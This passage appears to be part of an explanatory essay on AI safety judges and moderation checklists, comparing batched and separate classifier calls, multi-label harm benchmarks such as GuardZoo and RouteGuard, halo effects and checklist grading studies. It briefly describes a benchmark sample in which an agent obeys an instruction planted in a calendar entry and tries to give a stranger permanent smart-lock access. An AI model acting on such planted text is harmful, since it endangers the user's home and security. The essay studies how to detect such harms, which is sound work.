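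The published results also lack a comparison with one policy per prompt. In its user guide, OpenAI reports that adding policies causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", but it gives no figures and advises developers to experiment. It suggests compressing each policy to 300 to 600 tokens when there are several. According to OpenAI's technical report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer with that much data may prefer a dedicated classifier.

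### How often several categories apply

Data with one label per example can't show how often several violations occur together. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, estimate this using GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets. The samples include harmful requests, conversations and records of AI agents using tools.

The researchers relabelled every sample under a common set of fifteen categories. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 first labelled each sample independently. The researchers accepted the labels for the 20,133 samples where all three models gave the same verdict and categories. Human annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327.

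The result was 16,037 safe samples and 16,423 unsafe ones. Of the unsafe samples, 10,647 fell into one category and 5,776 (35.17%) fell into two or more.

That percentage doesn't estimate how often a deployed chatbot breaks several rules at once, because the researchers chose the source datasets for their coverage of different harms, and many samples are unsafe because of what the user asked for. The percentage also depends on how the categories are divided. Mo and colleagues merged some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which turned some double violations into single ones. In GMP, which used different texts and twelve categories, the share was 81%.

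The labelling may also have missed some secondary violations. The paper describes GuardZoo as human-annotated, but people settled the labels of only 38% of the samples. If all three models flagged a threat but missed the same privacy breach, their labels would agree and no annotator would see the sample. The true share of multiple violations could therefore be higher than 35%.

Several labels can describe one act or several separate problems. In one published example, an agent reads a calendar entry containing a planted instruction and tries to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. GuardZoo labels this single act as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. In the toothache reply, the dose, the diagnosis and the insult are separate problems, and a developer could fix any one of them without changing the others. A judge that gives the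 lock incident only one label has still found what went wrong, but a judge that reports only the dose in the toothache reply has missed two other problems. The 35% includes cases like the lock incident, and the paper gives no count of cases like the toothache reply.

### Fine-tuning and specialised experts

Mo and colleagues also used GuardZoo to test whether one model can handle all fifteen categories. They argue that different harms need different decision boundaries, which interfere with each other when a single model has to learn them all. RouteGuard instead divides the categories among five small expert models, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router model first reads the sample and lists the experts to consult, or returns an empty list if the sample seems safe. Each chosen expert names any violated categories in its area,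 and RouteGuard combines their answers.

RouteGuard doesn't check every sample for every category, as separate checks do. If the router sends the toothache reply only to the physical-harm expert, no expert checks it for the leaked diagnosis. The router is itself a language model writing a list, so it too could stop before the list is complete.

The researchers trained and tested the models on different samples from seven of the nine sources. They then tested some of the models on the two remaining sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, which none of the models had seen during this training. All figures are percentages:

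| Model | Unsafe F1 | Micro category F1 | Unsafe F1, held-out sources | Micro category F1, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, untuned | 80.23 | 37.50 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 91.26 | 71.84 | 36.94 | 23.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.46 | 70.35 | 66.11 | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.48 | 72.21 | 66.33 | 53.00 |

On the familiar sources, fine-tuning raises Qwen3Guard's category F1 by 34 points, and RouteGuard adds less than half a point more, which could easily be noise.

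The low scores before fine-tuning are weak evidence that guard models overlook violations. Untuned Llama Guard 3 8B had an unsafe F1 of 69.87 but a category F1 of only 13.79, which rose to 70.35 after fine-tuning. It had been trained on Meta's categories but was scored on GuardZoo's. A judge can correctly flag a reply as harmful and still score zero for its category because it labels the harm with a different name.

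RouteGuard's advantage is much larger on the held-out sources, where it beats fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B by 30 points of category F1. Much of that gain may come from recognising more samples as unsafe, because RouteGuard also leads by 29 points in unsafe F1. Category F1 covers only the samples that are truly unsafe, and a judge that calls one of them safe loses credit for all of that sample's categories. Llama Guard 3 is a more informative comparison because its unsafe F1 is almost the same as RouteGuard's. RouteGuard beats it by 6.6 points of category F1, which is decent evidence that RouteGuard names categories better on unfamiliar data, although the two systems start from different base models.

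In agent safety, the smallest expert reached a macro F1 of 94.37, compared with 80.64 for a single model of the same size trained on every category. But in social risks, which include hate speech and sexual content, the larger all-category models beat experts of their own size. With a small router, consulting two of five models each trained on every category gave a slightly higher macro F1 than using the specialised experts. Specialisation seems to help most when a category is unlike the others and the router is good enough to recognise it.

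ShieldGemma's results are weak evidence for using one prompt per category, because the model appears to flag too much. Untuned ShieldGemma-9B had a category F1 of 48.38, well above Qwen3Guard-8B's 37.50, but its safe/unsafe accuracy was only 63.74%, against 76.14%. Its accuracy, its unsafe F1 and the number of safe samples imply that it flagged about four in five safe samples as unsafe, while Qwen3Guard flagged between a quarter and just over a third. A judge that flags almost everything will find more of the categories in the unsafe samples, and category F1 doesn't measure its errors on the safe ones.

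The paper's appendix also lists the ShieldGemma models without their prompts, thresholds or any mapping between category names. It's unclear whether the researchers ran one prompt per category. The 27-billion-parameter version had a category F1 of 20.42, far below the 2-billion-parameter version's 48.51, so the setup may have mattered more than the design.

A more basic limitation of the averages is that a judge can score well without finding any secondary violations. A judge that named exactly one correct category for every unsafe sample would miss every secondary violation in the benchmark. If 35.17% of the samples have two categories and the rest have one, this judge would average 1 correct label and 0.35 missed labels per sample, giving it a micro F1 of 2/(2 + 0.35), or about 85%. If those 35.17% had three categories each, it would still score about 74%. Both figures are higher than RouteGuard's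 72.21%.

RouteGuard's real errors could be mostly on secondary violations, or spread evenly across all violations. Researchers could use GuardZoo's labels to help settle this by calculating recall separately for samples with one, two and three categories. Measuring masking would also require matched samples, as in the four-cell test.

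## One call for the whole checklist or one call for each category

Both kinds of checklist stop a judge from silently leaving out a category, but the judge reads different text in each. In a batched checklist, its answer about privacy depends on the other categories' definitions and the answers it has already written, as well as on the reply and the definition of privacy.

If x is the reply, dₖ the definition of category k and aₖ the judge's answer, the two designs draw that answer from different distributions:

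separate checks: p(aₖ | x, dₖ)

batched checklist: p(aₖ | x, d₁, …, dₙ, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

Once the clinic's judge has written "yes" for dangerous medical advice, that "yes" becomes part of the input for the privacy question and could push the answer either way. It might make the judge more likely to answer "yes" again, or the judge might treat the main problem as found and answer "no" to the remaining questions. If the prompt asks for an explanation before each answer, the earlier explanations also become part of the input.

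The extra definitions can affect even the first answer. With NVIDIA's twenty-three categories, the judge has to apply one definition and ignore twenty-two. It may confuse similar definitions, such as the clinic's categories for medical advice and self-harm, which both concern injury to the user. But seeing both definitions might also help the judge tell the two categories apart. A category's position in the list matters too, because each answer can depend on the ones before it.

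Separate checks remove these influences but may not prevent masking, because every call still contains the whole reply.

### The halo effect

The usual argument for separate checks is the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a broader definition from 1981, which covers any correlation between ratings of independent attributes.

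The halo effect is hard to measure because it requires the attributes to be independent, and they may not be. If chatbots that insult users also tend to give careless medical advice, an accurate judge's answers on the two categories will be correlated even without a halo effect.

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one attribute and holding the other fixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a test in which a model rates one attribute of something on a seven-point scale, then rates the same attribute again after the researchers add a good or bad description of an unrelated one. A shift in the rating towards the added description is a halo effect. The "A only" cell of the four-cell test applies the same idea to violations.

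It is still unclear whether AI judges are more prone to the halo effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve AI judges with human raters of student essays, measuring how much halo remained in each rater's scores for different traits. In the preregistered analysis, the AI judges averaged about 0.26 against a human baseline of 0.15. The gap barely exceeded the margin the researchers had set, and only five of the twelve judges exceeded it individually.

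The result reversed when the researchers put judges and humans through the same statistical calibration on two sets of essays. On one set, the median judge scored 0.19 and the two human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median judge scored 0.37 and the humans scored 0.53 and 0.59. The human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 in a calibration without the judges, so the score depends heavily on the calibration method. The researchers conclude that comparisons across calibrations or sets of essays cannot be interpreted, including the one they had registered.

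For a developer choosing between prompts, it is more useful to compare how the same judge answers the same questions in one call and in several. That choice doesn't require the comparison with humans.

### A small judge that became more lenient

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Each question had its own rubric, and the judge marked each criterion true or false for a given response. The two judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion. They assessed responses from two models smaller than either judge. Combining the two judges, two responding models and two subjects gave eight settings.

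The researchers used the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) as the correct answers. Batching lowered the judges' accuracy in seven of the eight settings. When the researchers asked a judge the same question five times, its answers agreed with each other less often under batching, again in seven of the eight settings.

The small judge's results worsened the most. It returned "true" more often at every position in the rubric, with the largest increases early and in the middle. Its explanations also became less likely to support its verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less on all measures.

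The drift was strong at the start of the list, where the judge had few or no earlier answers to copy. This suggests that the longer prompt itself had an effect, and that the judge was not just copying its earlier answers. But the researchers kept each rubric in its original order, so the effects of position and content can't be separated. If rubric writers tend to put basic requirements first and pitfalls last, the pattern could reflect the kind of criterion as much as its place in the list.

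The prompts also contained different examples, which could have produced some of the drift. The single-criterion prompt had three worked examples, all with the correct answer "false". The batched prompt replaced them with a sample answer that read true, false, true. A 3-billion-parameter model could easily pick up a preference from examples like these. The experiment shows that this batched prompt made the small judge more lenient, but not how much of the change came from batching itself.

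Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of judgment as training rewards. Their training method compares eight responses to the same question, so a group provides no training signal if all eight get the same reward. On science questions with the small judge, batching raised the share of such groups from 4.7% to 25.3% for one of the models being trained and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the share barely moved for the first model and rose from 4.3% to 7.6% for the second.

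Batching harmed the trained models less than one might expect from those figures. Batched judging gave the better average score in six of sixteen comparisons, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model as both the judge and the model being trained, each design scored higher in two of four comparisons. Batching appears to worsen a small judge's individual answers more reliably than it harms the model trained on them.

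### Requirements and violations

Most criteria in a quality rubric state something a good response should do, so a judge that drifts towards "true" will miss failures on them. For example, it will credit a response for mentioning a drug's side effects when the response never mentions them.

On a safety checklist, by contrast, "yes" is usually the bad answer, as in "Does the reply reveal another patient's information?" The two possible explanations for the drift in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would have opposite effects here. If batching makes a judge more inclined to say yes to anything, the judge will raise false alarms. If batching makes a judge more generous to the response, the judge will answer "no" more often and miss violations.

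The published accuracy figures can't show whether the small judge is generous or just tends to say "true". Some of the rubrics include undesirable behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues reversed the answers on those items before calculating error rates, so that "positive" always meant good for the response's reward. They then pooled these items with the ordinary requirements. The small judge gave too many positive answers in the pooled results. Generosity would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to say "true" if requirements greatly outnumber undesirable items.

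The clinic could find out by wording each category both ways. For privacy, the two versions would be "The reply reveals sensitive information about another person" and "The reply reveals no sensitive information about another person". The clinic would then run each version in both designs. If batching increases "yes" answers to both wordings, the judge has a bias towards "yes". If it increases "yes" only for the second, the judge has become more lenient about privacy. Without such a test on a particular judge, there is no good reason to assume that its answers to a list of violations will drift in the same direction as answers to a medical rubric.

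### Comparing two responses on several criteria

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges that can read images, provides the clearest evidence that answers influence one another. Each item has an image, a question and two responses, and the judge decides which response is better on each of up to five criteria. The benchmark has 299 open-ended items and 126 reasoning items. Nine PhD students labeled them, assessing one criterion at a time.

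The researchers tested four models with a separate prompt for each criterion and then with one joint prompt covering all the criteria. In the joint prompt, they told the judge not to let its judgment of one criterion influence its judgment of another.

Two of their measures matter most here. Average accuracy is the share of individual criteria that the judge gets right. Trade-off sensitivity uses only items where humans preferred one response on some criteria and the other response on others. It is the share of these items where the judge's preferences also differ between criteria on which the humans' preferences differed. A judge strongly affected by a halo would prefer the same response on everything and score close to zero. All figures are percentages, with separate prompts first and the joint prompt second:

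| Judge | Accuracy, open-ended | Trade-off sensitivity, open-ended | Accuracy, reasoning | Trade-off sensitivity, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 38.8 | 69.8 → 63.2 | 84.4 → 58.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 62.6 → 60.7 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 78.9 → 82.6 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 → 68.8 | 64.6 → 58.7 | 80.9 → 75.6 | 83.5 → 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 → 67.1 | 66.5 → 62.6 | 73.1 → 71.0 | 75.9 → 56.9 |

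Trade-off sensitivity fell in seven of the eight comparisons. GPT-4o's score on open-ended items dropped to 38.8%, which is worse than chance, because a judge that flipped a coin for each criterion would give different answers on a conflicting pair half the time.

The effect on accuracy was less predictable. GPT-5 improved on both kinds of item, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one and declined on the other, and GPT-4o lost about five to seven points on both. So a joint prompt can make a judge's answers more alike while keeping their average accuracy about the same or even raising it.

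One published case shows how the answers became more alike. The task was to give a man's age as a single ten-year bracket and describe his hair. The first response gave "30s" but invented details about period clothing. The second invented nothing but gave "late 30s to early 40s", which spans two decades. With separate prompts, o4-mini preferred the first response for completeness and the second for factual accuracy, matching the human labels. With the joint prompt, it preferred the first on both. Under factual accuracy, it again criticised the second response's age range, although that was a failure to follow instructions, and overlooked the first response's invented clothing details.

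A moderation judge could make the same mistake. After marking the toothache reply for dangerous medical advice, it might cite the dose again under self-harm. The second flag would be a false alarm, but it would look well supported because the judge could quote a real sentence from the reply.

More uniform answers can also raise an exact-match score without improving the judge. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on each of two criteria. It gets both right on 49% of items if its errors are independent, but on 70% if it always makes the two errors on the same items. Something like this may have happened to o4-mini on the open-ended items. With the joint prompt, its average accuracy fell by almost a point, but the share of items on which it got every criterion right rose from 32.8% to 36.8%.

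Separate prompts don't guarantee independent answers either. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model, had a trade-off sensitivity of only 34.5% on open-ended items even when it was given one criterion at a time. A version trained to reason before answering reached 66.5%. The lower score could reflect a halo effect from the responses themselves, or simply a bias toward whichever response comes first.

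The benchmark probably exaggerates how much the halo effect would matter in ordinary use, because Xiong and colleagues selected items for disagreement between criteria. Human preferences conflict across criteria in 69% of the open-ended items and 87% of the reasoning ones. When one response is better on every criterion, a judge is right to prefer it on all of them. The benchmark also has judges choose between two responses, which is a different task from checking one response for violations.

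### Newer judges on nine datasets

For recent models, the best evidence comes from Rao and Callison-Burch. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their vendors' faster and cheaper tiers, on 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion. The pairs come from nine panels that they sampled from seven public benchmarks with human labels. Two panels, RiceChem (students' chemistry answers) and HealthBench (chatbots' replies to health questions), have only yes/no criteria. The other seven use a scale for most criteria.

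Each judge assessed every pair twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from separate calls to a single call. A plus sign means the single call was more accurate.

| Panel | Criteria per output | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health replies) | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
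| LFQA (long answers) | 3 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 4 | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| USR-TC (dialogue replies) | 5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| USR-PC (dialogue replies) | 5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 6 | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 7 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| FED-Turn (dialogue turns) | 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 10 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |

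Thirteen changes are positive, eleven are negative and three are zero. Four have 95% intervals that exclude zero: the two large gains on ELLIPSE, Luna's loss on LFQA and Gemini's loss on HelpSteer2. Only the ELLIPSE gains remain significant in the main analysis after correction for 27 comparisons.

Those gains are weak evidence that batching helps in general. All three judges marked the essays far more harshly than the human raters did, and Luna's accuracy with separate calls was only 14.1%. Giving Luna and Gemini the whole rubric made them less harsh and brought their scores closer to the human ones. But Luna's accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%. With the essays excluded, batching lowered accuracy by 0.5 points for Luna and 0.7 for Gemini and raised it by 1.2 for DeepSeek, and none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

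The two yes/no panels are closest to a moderation checklist. All six changes in them are small enough that Rao and Callison-Burch count the designs as equally accurate, using a five-point margin they chose after seeing the data. RiceChem is a better test of a checklist than HealthBench, because it has about seven criteria per answer and HealthBench has only two per reply.

Although the two designs were similarly accurate, Luna's verdict differed between them on 24.3% of pairs, Gemini's on 11.6% and DeepSeek's on 22.6%. Much of that is ordinary randomness, because repeating an identical whole-rubric call on a sample of the outputs changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts. On the same sample, switching designs changed 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than repeating the call did. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of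 this difference. Switching designs might hardly matter for a benchmark that reports averages, but a company that uses the verdicts to block individual replies would block different ones.

Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls with Luna and Gemini, while DeepSeek's billed cost was about 1.2 times as high. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests, but the cost rose less than that because the judge writes an explanation for each criterion in either design. A practical disadvantage of batching is that one failed call loses the verdicts on every criterion for that output. Nine of DeepSeek's separate calls failed and lost nine verdicts, while five failed whole-rubric calls lost twenty-four.

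### Errors that both designs share

Rao and Callison-Burch mainly wanted to know whether cheaper "decision models" could replace language models as judges. A decision model reads the whole rubric and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. The main findings were the same in both designs. Jev, one of the study's two decision models, was significantly less accurate than a language model in only four of 27 comparisons with separate calls and three of 27 with whole-rubric calls.

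The different judges also tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 84 most confident errors on the seven panels with rating scales and checked the language models' answers to the same pairs. With separate calls, 96.0% of the models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. With whole-rubric calls, 96.8% did. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters disagreed about 62 of the 72 pairs that came from panels with several raters.

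Because the judges shared these errors, there were few cases where a second judge could correct the first. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model answers first and passes its uncertain cases to one of the three language models. The best such system beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even though the researchers chose the cut-off for "uncertain" on the same data they scored. If all the available judges miss a subtle privacy breach, asking about it in a separate call or sending it to another model may produce the same wrong answer.

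### Judge size, list length and order

Batching clearly hurt the weakest judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, which became more lenient and less consistent. GPT-OSS-20B changed little, and the 2026 models showed no general loss of accuracy. But size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was a large model and had the worst losses in *Multi-Crit*. GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers, whereas GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the three judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested all do. Reasoning may let a judge consider each criterion before it gives its first answer. That would fit the results, although o4-mini still lost five points on reasoning items.

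There is less evidence on list length. In Rao and Callison-Burch's results, losses aren't larger on longer rubrics, and the two clearest losses are on rubrics of three and four criteria. But the panels differ in much more than length, and none has more than ten criteria per output, so we can't tell from them what would happen with NVIDIA's twenty-three categories. A direct test would keep the privacy question fixed and vary the number of other categories.

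Only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of category order directly, and their measurement has the confounds described above. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the answer options within a criterion, which does not control for the order of the criteria themselves. The clinic could test for an order effect without new labels by rotating its four categories through four orders, so that each category appears once in every position, and comparing recall by position.

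These studies also mostly concern quality, such as whether an answer is complete or an essay is coherent. Even the health rubrics mainly cover what a good reply should do. In moderation, most replies violate nothing, so the correct answer to most questions is "no". A long batched checklist might have twenty "no" answers in a row before one that should be "yes". None of these studies tested whether such a run makes a judge more likely to answer "no" again.

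The clinic could measure this for real violations by running the four-cell test twice on the same replies, once with each design. Suppose a dangerous dose lowers the judge's recall of privacy breaches by 20 points in a batched checklist and by 5 points with separate checks. Batching the questions would account for 15 of the 20 points, and separate checks would recover them. The other 5 points would come from the reply itself, and rearranging the questions probably wouldn't recover them.

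## When a checklist is more accurate than an overall judgment, and when it is less

A checklist can be less accurate than one overall judgment, however a developer arranges the questions. Published comparisons have had mixed results. On legal answers, a judge that worked through a list of requirements agreed with experts far more than a judge that gave a single score. On chatbots' responses to harmful requests, splitting the judgment into criteria roughly doubled the judge's error.

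Most of these studies grade quality, such as whether a summary is fluent or a legal answer is complete, and most compare the judge with a single human score for each output. They show whether a checklist produces a better total score, but give only indirect evidence of whether it finds secondary violations.

### Yes/no questions and agreement between judges

In *CheckEval*, the best-known case for checklists, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that language models disagree about ratings from 1 to 5 because a quality such as fluency covers several things at once and nothing defines the difference between a 3 and a 4. Their method replaces the rating with yes/no questions, about 25 for each quality when the outputs are summaries.

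People first divide each quality into parts (fluency becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability) and write a seed question for each part, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. GPT-4o then writes variations and more specific versions, and removes questions that overlap or don't fit. The judge answers the questions in batches, and the score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

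The researchers gave twelve judges summaries from the SummEval benchmark and dialogue replies from Topical-Chat, all of which people had already rated. They compared CheckEval with G-Eval, a 2023 method that asks for one rating per quality. All twelve judges are models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are dated. The table shows how well the judges agreed with one another, first with G-Eval and then with CheckEval. On both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

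| Judges | Summaries, Krippendorff's α | Summaries, Fleiss' κ | Dialogue, Krippendorff's α | Dialogue, Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.09 → 0.48 | 0.19 → 0.48 | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| Three large open models | 0.05 → 0.67 | 0.16 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Three GPT models | 0.08 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.56 | 0.04 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Three small open models | 0.06 → 0.24 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.17 |

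On the summaries, agreement improves greatly by both Krippendorff's α and Fleiss' κ. On the dialogues, α rises enormously, but κ barely improves for the GPT models and the small models. Agreement on yes/no answers is also hard to compare with agreement on a five-point rating, although Lee and colleagues report that the change of format doesn't explain the whole gain.

Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as when all three overlook a leaked diagnosis. Accuracy improved less than agreement did. The twelve judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from about 0.40 to 0.48 on the summaries and from about 0.48 to 0.55 on the dialogues. Much of that gain came from judges that had done badly with ratings. On the summaries, GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Mistral Small got worse on the dialogues, falling from 0.58 to 0.47.

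The human-written questions seem to account for most of the correlation. Without the questions that GPT-4o added, it still averaged 0.46 on the summaries and 0.53 on the dialogues.

In one of the paper's smaller checks, three people answered the checklist for 20 summaries, and their checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.69 with the original human ratings. So even when humans fill it in, a checklist measures something a little different from an overall impression. An AI judge could answer every question exactly as a person would and still look inaccurate against the ratings.

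*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) builds on CheckEval and reports better agreement between judges and better self-consistency. It attributes these gains to an "error buffer". If several questions cover the same quality, a judge that misunderstands one will probably get the others right, so the total score barely changes. This is a good argument for splitting fluency into 25 questions, but it doesn't apply to a moderation checklist with one question per category. If the clinic's judge misunderstands the only privacy question, no other answer makes up for the error.

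Some of the more recent support for checklists doesn't compare them with overall scores. Zhou and Tan (2026) report in *AutoChecklist* that several ways of generating checklists align significantly with human preferences and quality ratings, but an overall score can also do that.

### A list of requirements for each legal question

The most impressive results in favor of checklists come from law. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses 224 questions about US law, each with a gold answer. Attorneys marked the information in each gold answer that any good answer must contain. The paper's method, DeCE, measures recall and precision. For recall, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) turns the required information into a list of criteria, an average of 4.4 per question, and checks whether the answer meets each one. For precision, the model splits the answer into separate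 statements and checks whether the gold answer supports each one.

DeCE then combines precision P and recall R into

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

which is like F1 but gives more weight to recall. An answer with perfect recall and a precision of 0.42 scores 0.78, while an answer with perfect precision and a recall of 0.42 scores only 0.48.

Four legal experts assessed 100 answers, from five models on 20 of the questions. The researchers compared DeCE with other methods that used the same gold answers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet again doing the judging or extracting the claims:

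| Method | What the judge does | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | rates the answer from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker | splits both answers into claims and checks them in both directions | 0.38 |
| G-Eval | rates precision and recall | 0.42 |
| GPTScore | rates precision and recall | 0.48 |
| DeCE | checks listed requirements and individual statements | 0.78 |

Asking separately about precision and recall helped a little. Splitting everything into claims, as RAGChecker does, helped even less. Yu and colleagues attribute this to RAGChecker treating all claims as equally important, whereas a lawyer cares much more about the controlling statute than about a loosely related case. If they are right, the benefit came from having a list of the right items, and splitting by itself contributed little.

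The comparison has a serious problem, though. The correlations in the table are with an F2 score that the researchers calculated from the experts' assessments of whether each of the 100 answers met the criteria and whether its content was accurate and relevant. The experts also gave GPT-4o's answers an overall grade, but the correlations don't use those grades. DeCE was therefore predicting a human score produced in much the same way as its own. The single-score judge had a different task, so some of its low correlation doesn't reflect the quality of its judgment. Only one expert annotated each answer, so agreement between experts can't be measured.

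The single score concealed Gemini 2.5 Pro's low precision, which may be the more useful result for this topic. The model had the best average grade, 3.56 out of 4, and the judge rated 71.3% of its answers "excellent". But DeCE gave it a median recall of about 1 and a median precision of only about 0.42. A typical answer covered what it had to, but more than half of it had no support in the gold answer. Some of the unsupported statements were probably fine, because a gold answer can't list every valid authority, but a developer who looked only at the grades would not have known to check them.

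### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

The strongest evidence against decomposition is a study from the research organisation RAND. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of getting a language model to grade open-ended work. The simplest, called single rubric, puts the whole rubric into one call and asks for one score. Two others also ask for one score but change the prompt. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. In the other, a program called DSPy tunes the instructions automatically.

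The remaining two methods split the judgment. In the list-of-items method, which is close to separate checks, the judge makes a separate yes/no call for each item and the program adds up the results. In criteria decomposition, OpenAI's o4-mini turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and the final score is a weighted combination of the judge's scores on them. The idea comes from *HD-Eval* (2024), which also has language models draft finer criteria from broader ones.

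The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The material came from four benchmarks with expert grades: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 48 answers about specialised biology (BioTAQ), logs of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA), and 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests (HarmBench). For HarmBench, three people each marked whether the response carried out the harmful behavior, and the researchers added their marks into a score from 0 to 3.

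The study's headline result is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, not with criteria decomposition. The baseline on HarmBench was Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading, and on TwistDNA it was the small GPT-4.1 nano. Criteria decomposition also beat Prometheus, by 11 to 17 points, with four of the five judges.

The table below directly compares the single rubric, listed first, with the splitting method. Error is the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

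| Judge | HarmBench, criteria decomposition | PERSUADE, criteria decomposition | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.4 → 21.8 | 12.8 → 14.2 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10.5 → 19.6 | 11.9 → 15.5 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.6 → 25.1 | 12.9 → 16.7 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |
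| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3 → 38.7 | 13.6 → 18.0 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

Criteria decomposition did worse in all ten comparisons. The loss was modest on the essays, and nearly zero with GPT-4.1, but on HarmBench its error was 1.7 to 2.9 times as high.

On BioTAQ, the list of items reduced the error of the three smaller judges compared with the single rubric, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and slightly increased the error of the two larger ones. On TwistDNA, it was worse for all five. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, since BioTAQ has only 48 answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. They recommend using the single rubric by default and trying the list of items only with small judges or long lists, after checking it against the single rubric.

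### What the HarmBench result can't settle

I don't think the HarmBench results in the first column should count for much against category checklists, even though HarmBench is about safety. The reason is how the study produced the second number in each cell.

The people who labelled HarmBench answered one question, whether the response carried out the harmful behavior the user had requested. Criteria decomposition split that question into three criteria with three subcriteria each. A category checklist instead asks one question about each of several different violations. The clinic, for example, would ask "does the reply reveal another patient's information?" as a single question rather than divide it into nine weighted parts.

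Splitting a yes/no question into nine questions this way can create error even when the judge answers each one sensibly. If the three people usually agreed, most of the true scores are 0 or 3, and a weighted combination of nine answers will rarely equal either. If one of the nine questions were about the amount of detail, a long, careful refusal could raise the harm score.

The criteria and weights were also weak. The researchers tuned the weights on 85 synthetic examples, written by GPT-4.1 and checked by o4-mini, and suspect that the method overfitted to those examples. A human reviewed the criteria that o4-mini produced and changed none. In the legal study, by contrast, experts modified about 12% of the model-written criteria, discarded 0.7% and added another 2%.

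None of the judges was a reasoning model, because Dev and colleagues wanted low costs and reproducible answers. There is a little evidence that reasoning judges can benefit from splitting the judgment. In *SCAN* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was 56.9% accurate when it judged answers directly and 61.3% accurate when it used separate metrics. Raising accuracy further, to as much as 69.6%, required comparing answers from several models beforehand and giving the judge baseline answers.

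Finally, the target was one overall score. A judge would have gotten no credit for noticing a privacy breach in addition to the requested harm, so the study didn't test whether splitting the judgment helps find secondary violations.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

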